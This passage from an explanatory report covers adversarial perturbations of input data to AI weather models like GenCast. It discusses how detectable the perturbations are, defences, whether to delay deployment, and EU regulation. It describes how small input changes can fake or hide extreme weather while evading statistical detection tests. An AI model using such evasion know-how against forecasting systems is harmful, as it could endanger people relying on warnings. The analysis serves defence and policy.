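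| DP-Attacker (older method) | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

They conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

Imgrund and colleagues limit the increase in noise to "0.25 % of the standard deviation of the background error". This could mean either that the perturbation itself is 0.25% or that total noise rises by 0.25%, but their results fit the second reading better. A 0.25% rise requires a perturbation of about 7%, and Ueyama and colleagues set the budget to 0.07 "in normalized units, following the original implementation" when they reran the attack. They don't say what the units are, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The calculations below therefore treat 0.25% as the rise in total noise.

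The test is more powerful when it can use more values because, even without tampering, the noise measured in *n* independent values typically differs from its true level by a fraction 1/√(2*n*). The table assumes a test that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 uses.

| Data tested | Number of values | Typical chance variation | Increase that the test catches half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable at one height | 65,160 | 0.28% | 0.86% |
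| One complete state of the atmosphere | 5 million | 0.032% | 0.10% |
| A week of states, two a day | 70 million | 0.008% | 0.026% |

Faking extreme wind requires an average increase of about 0.08%. That increase would be easy to detect if the attacker altered a whole week of data, but the attack on GenCast alters only two states.

A detection rate is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which Imgrund and colleagues do not state. A test for extra noise flags tampered data at least as often as clean data, so a detection rate of 0.20% for rain implies a false-alarm rate no higher than that. With five million values and an increase of 0.08%, the test would detect 81% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 58% at a rate of 1%, and only 4% at a rate of one in 100,000. The reported detection rate of 3% for wind therefore suggests a very strict test. A weather service that tested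 two analyses a day at the 1% rate would get a false alarm about every 50 days, which might be acceptable in return for catching more than half of the attacks.

In practice the test would do much worse, because natural noise does change. If the short forecast were 1% less accurate than usual during a stormy week, the extra noise would be 12 times the attacker's. Errors at neighbouring points also resemble each other, so five million values contain far less information than five million independent ones. If they contained only as much as 50,000 independent values, the noise would have to increase by about 1% for the test to have an even chance of detecting it. Imgrund and colleagues are right that a weather service could not rely on this test, but their percentages make the attack look harder to detect than their own assumptions imply.

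The result is weak evidence about tests that look for patterns instead of the total amount of noise. A perturbation that puts wind and pressure out of balance gets the same score as random noise of the same size. Imgrund and colleagues suggest looking for such physical inconsistencies, because their attack is not designed to avoid them. But they warn that measurement errors also make genuine data inconsistent, and that real extreme weather is unusual by definition.

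Ueyama and colleagues reran the attack and found possible signs of tampering. In their tests, GenCast removed the noise in 20 steps. From about the fourteenth step, the values inside its network moved sharply away from those that real weather produces, even outside the target area. The attack also changed where GenCast forecast extreme rain in the rest of the world. The altered forecast scored only 0.47 to 0.58 against the original, on a scale where 1 means that the two agree about where such rain will fall.

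Nobody has turned these clues into a detector and measured its false alarms. Both comparisons need information a weather service would not have at the time, such as the forecast from unaltered data. Ueyama and colleagues' own method also removed most of the rain while disturbing the network much less, so a detector trained on one kind of attack could miss another.

### Defences against each goal

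Some defences work well against attacks that fake a storm but do nothing against attacks that hide a real one. Nobody has tested most of these defences on an operational system, so the table combines published arguments with reasoning about how each attack would work.

| Defence | Economic harm | Social disruption | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based check after the AI predicts an extreme | Weak, because a modest error triggers no check | Good | None, because a calm forecast triggers no check |
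| Comparison with a physics-based forecast every time | Limited, because models often differ by small amounts | Good | Good, if someone investigates a lone forecast of calm |
| Adversarial training | Uncertain, and small errors may stay easy to produce | Could make the attack easier to notice | Could make the attack easier to notice |
| Trusted data only | Good, at a cost in accuracy | Good, at a cost in accuracy | Good, but worse forecasts also endanger people |
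| Guarded stations | Good against fraud at one station | Weak for global forecasts | Useful where a warning depends on a few stations |
| Human review | Weak, because trading software can act first | Good | Good for a visible storm, weaker for a heatwave |
| Closed model weights | Slows traders | Slows outsiders | Slows outsiders, but a state may build a substitute |

**Physics-based forecasts.** Imgrund and colleagues consider running a physics-based model only when the AI model predicts an extreme, which would keep most forecasts fast. They reject this because an attack that conceals a disaster wouldn't trigger the check. ECMWF and NOAA already avoid this problem by running both kinds of model all the time. But both models usually start from the same analysis, so altered data could mislead both.

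A second AI model is a weak check against tampering. Across all of Ueyama and colleagues' events, perturbations calculated for GenCast removed 48% of the rain from GraphCast's forecasts, about half as much as from GenCast's, and brought 81% of the extreme values below the threshold. The same test with an NWP model would show how much protection the present arrangement offers, but no one has published one.

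Even a good comparison would produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose someone alters one forecast in 10,000, and the two models disagree strongly on 90% of altered forecasts and 5% of unaltered ones. In 10,000 forecasts, there would be about 500 strong disagreements without tampering and about one caused by it. Forecasters should therefore do a quick check, such as looking at the latest satellite images, before they discard a forecast because of a disagreement.

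Some disagreements come from routine upgrades. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) reports that some AI models are sensitive to updates of ECMWF's physics system. Their forecasts can get worse when the analysis changes, even if nobody has changed the AI model. The paper also notes that national weather services increasingly see routine automatic verification, with feedback between forecasters and developers, as essential to forecast quality. Verification records would help a service tell an upgrade problem from tampering, but only after some forecasts had gone wrong.

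Newer models may make a long deception harder by forecasting more often. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a Google model that can start a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours, so an attacker who wanted to hide a storm for two days would have to falsify 48 forecasts rather than eight. But the model also takes in raw observations alongside the analysis, which may make deception easier because these observations skip the weighing in data assimilation that would weaken a false value.

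Developers can use adversarial training, in which a model trains on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be too expensive for the best weather models, or to make them less accurate. Mahendran and colleagues add that a small change in the atmosphere sometimes should change the forecast, unlike a sticker on a stop sign, which should never change what a car's camera recognises. A model trained to ignore small changes might therefore miss the beginning of a real storm.

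Training would not have to stop every attack to be useful. Total noise rises roughly with the square of the perturbation, so if training forced an attacker to double the perturbation, the noise increase from faking extreme wind would go from 0.08% to 0.32%, above the limit Imgrund and colleagues set for their attacker.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tried such training on a general forecasting model. For river flow, training reduced the average error from 12.06 to 10.10 under attack and from 10.62 to 7.35 without an attack. But an attack then added 2.75 to the error, compared with 1.44 before training. For traffic in San Francisco, training reduced the error under attack by 5% but raised the error without an attack by 6%. These attacks were designed only to make the forecast worse, whereas someone attacking a weather model would want a particular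 false forecast.

A mathematical guarantee would be better than a test, because a new attack could not overturn it. One technique, randomised smoothing, replaces the model *f* with its average over many noisy copies of the input:

*g*(*x*) = E[*f*(*x* + *e*)], where *e* is random noise with standard deviation σ in each input value.

The average changes more gradually than the original model's output, so it is possible to calculate how far an attacker could move it. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) extends this technique, developed mainly for classifiers, to a model that predicts one number, which could be the wind speed over a city.

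The number of input values makes such a guarantee impractical for weather models. The usual guarantee depends on the total size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) divided by σ. If an attacker changes five million values by 7% of the background error each, the total is 0.07 × √5,000,000, or about 157 times the background error. For a useful guarantee, σ would have to be of a similar size. The service would then be adding random errors more than 100 times as large as the normal ones to every value, which would erase the information about today's weather. Imgrund and colleagues note that no weather model with such a guarantee exists.

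For military and space operations, Imgrund and colleagues recommend using only data from trusted and carefully checked sources. This addresses all three goals because it keeps false values out, but it can also exclude useful data. A European service that trusted only European satellites would lose most of its satellite coverage of the oceans. An attacker can also compromise a trusted source without its owner noticing.

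A service could instead keep all the data and occasionally run a second analysis without one operator's satellites. If a storm appeared in the forecast only when that operator's data were left out, forecasters would have a reason to investigate those data. This wouldn't prove tampering, because leaving out good data also changes forecasts. Each extra analysis would also take supercomputer time.

Security at the source matters more for simple fraud. The op-ed recommends continuous monitoring of stations, and a guard or a camera might have been enough to prevent the tampering in Paris. Neither would stop a satellite operator from tampering with its own data. To limit intrusions into its own computers, ECMWF divides its network into security zones, so that someone who breaks into one does not automatically reach the rest.

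The op-ed also calls for everyone who handles the data, from station operators to the people who act on the forecast, to report anomalies. Parts of such a system already exist. Every three months, ECMWF compares its station list with a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) database, and a programme run by European weather services routinely monitors the quality of ground-based data. These checks deal mainly with accidental errors, but an altered station would show up in the same records.

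**Human review.** People noticed the false readings in Paris, and forecasters are a strong barrier to a false evacuation because they decide whether to issue the warning. Arif and colleagues also expect that a meteorologist could easily spot their crudest attack, which put no limit on the size of the changes. But review depends on someone having a reason to look, and a forecast of an ordinary week attracts little attention. A trading program can also buy or sell before any forecaster has seen the map.

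Imgrund and colleagues think that keeping a model's parameters secret would significantly hinder the attack, though an attacker could sometimes use a similar open model instead. Secrecy would not help with models whose parameters are already public, because anyone may have kept a copy.

Secrecy would also hinder science. Mahendran and colleagues point out that openness lets other researchers correct errors, study how a model works and build on it. Outside researchers found the weakness in GenCast because they could run the model themselves. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) presents ways to change a model's internal workings in order to understand them, but acknowledges that someone could use the same methods to distort operational forecasts. Closing the weights might be worthwhile against traders with few resources, but it would only slow down a state, and it would hamper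 every researcher looking for flaws.

### Whether to delay the use of AI models

Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust the sources of their data. No global weather service can meet that condition, because they all depend on satellites and stations that other countries operate. Taken literally, the recommendation would mean delaying indefinitely. ECMWF put its first AI model into operation two months before the paper first appeared in April 2025.

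Mahendran and colleagues judge the danger differently, stressing the effort an attack would take and the lack of any known case on an operational system. They recommend monitoring, security tests and open communication about risks, but do not ask for a delay. Two ECMWF employees reviewed their white paper, but it does not represent ECMWF's views. The op-ed, co-written by someone who helps develop ECMWF's AI model, calls the risks "relatively manageable for now" but warns that they could grow into much bigger problems.

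No attacks are known, but a small one could have gone unnoticed, because a slightly altered wind forecast could easily pass for an ordinary error. An attack that hid a hurricane would be easier to detect, because forecasters investigate failures that large and could rerun the model on the stored data. The lack of known attacks is therefore better evidence that nobody has hidden a disaster than that nobody has altered a forecast to move a price. The record is also short, because weather services have operated these models for less than two years.

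Delaying the use of AI models also does harm, because they have improved some forecasts that people rely on. Suppose they save a country €50 million a year and a successful attack would cost it €2 billion. Going without them would be worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack were above 2.5% a year. Nobody knows the real probability, and the experiments can't supply it because they show only what altered data can do.

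Instead of delaying deployment, a weather service can run AI models alongside its physics-based model. It then gets much of the benefit of AI and keeps a forecast that Mahendran and colleagues consider infeasible to attack. The argument for delay is much stronger if the service plans to switch off its physics-based model or let AI forecasts trigger warnings without human review.

### Rules and guidance

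According to Mahendran and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting because sovereign states are responsible for issuing weather warnings and advice. This is their interpretation, not a court ruling, and it concerns only forecasting itself. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk according to how people use them, so a company that builds a forecast into another product would still have to check whether the Act covers that product.

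The Act's requirements for high-risk systems fit the problem well. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits and notice anomalies. Its developers must guard against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as adversarial observations. Mahendran and colleagues want weather services to adopt these requirements through voluntary codes of conduct, which the Act encourages for systems outside the high-risk category. They have been working on practical guidelines that could serve as a model.

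Technical standards offer less help so far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a classification of attacks on AI systems and possible defences, but it notes a lack of standard tests for attacks that alter a model's input, so organisations have to rely on teams that try to break into their systems. Mahendran and colleagues find that international standards do not yet cover the subject extensively, and recommend outside audits and security certification.

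A voluntary code could commit a weather service to test each new AI model against known attacks, keep an independent forecast running and report suspicious data to other services. It would be less effective against the attacker that Imgrund and colleagues worry about most, a state willing to falsify its own satellite data, because that state would have little reason to follow a code that forecasters wrote for themselves.
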